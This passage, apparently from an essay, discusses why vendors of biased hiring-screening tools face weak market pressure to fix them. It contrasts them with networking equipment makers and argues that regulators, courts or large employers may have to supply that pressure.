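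The penalty for leaving bias in place needn't come from a government, as Kun points out. Makers of networking equipment have their products tested because nobody would buy a WiFi hotspot that worked with only some devices. But the buyer of a bad hotspot suffers from the flaw directly. An employer that buys a biased screening tool may never notice the good candidates it lost, and the people the tool rejected aren't the vendor's customers. Publicity can make up for this when a company is famous and the flaw is easy to see in a photograph. For an obscure vendor whose tool marks applicants down for career breaks, the pressure will probably have to come from a regulator, a court, or large employers that refuse to renew the contract until a second test shows improvement.
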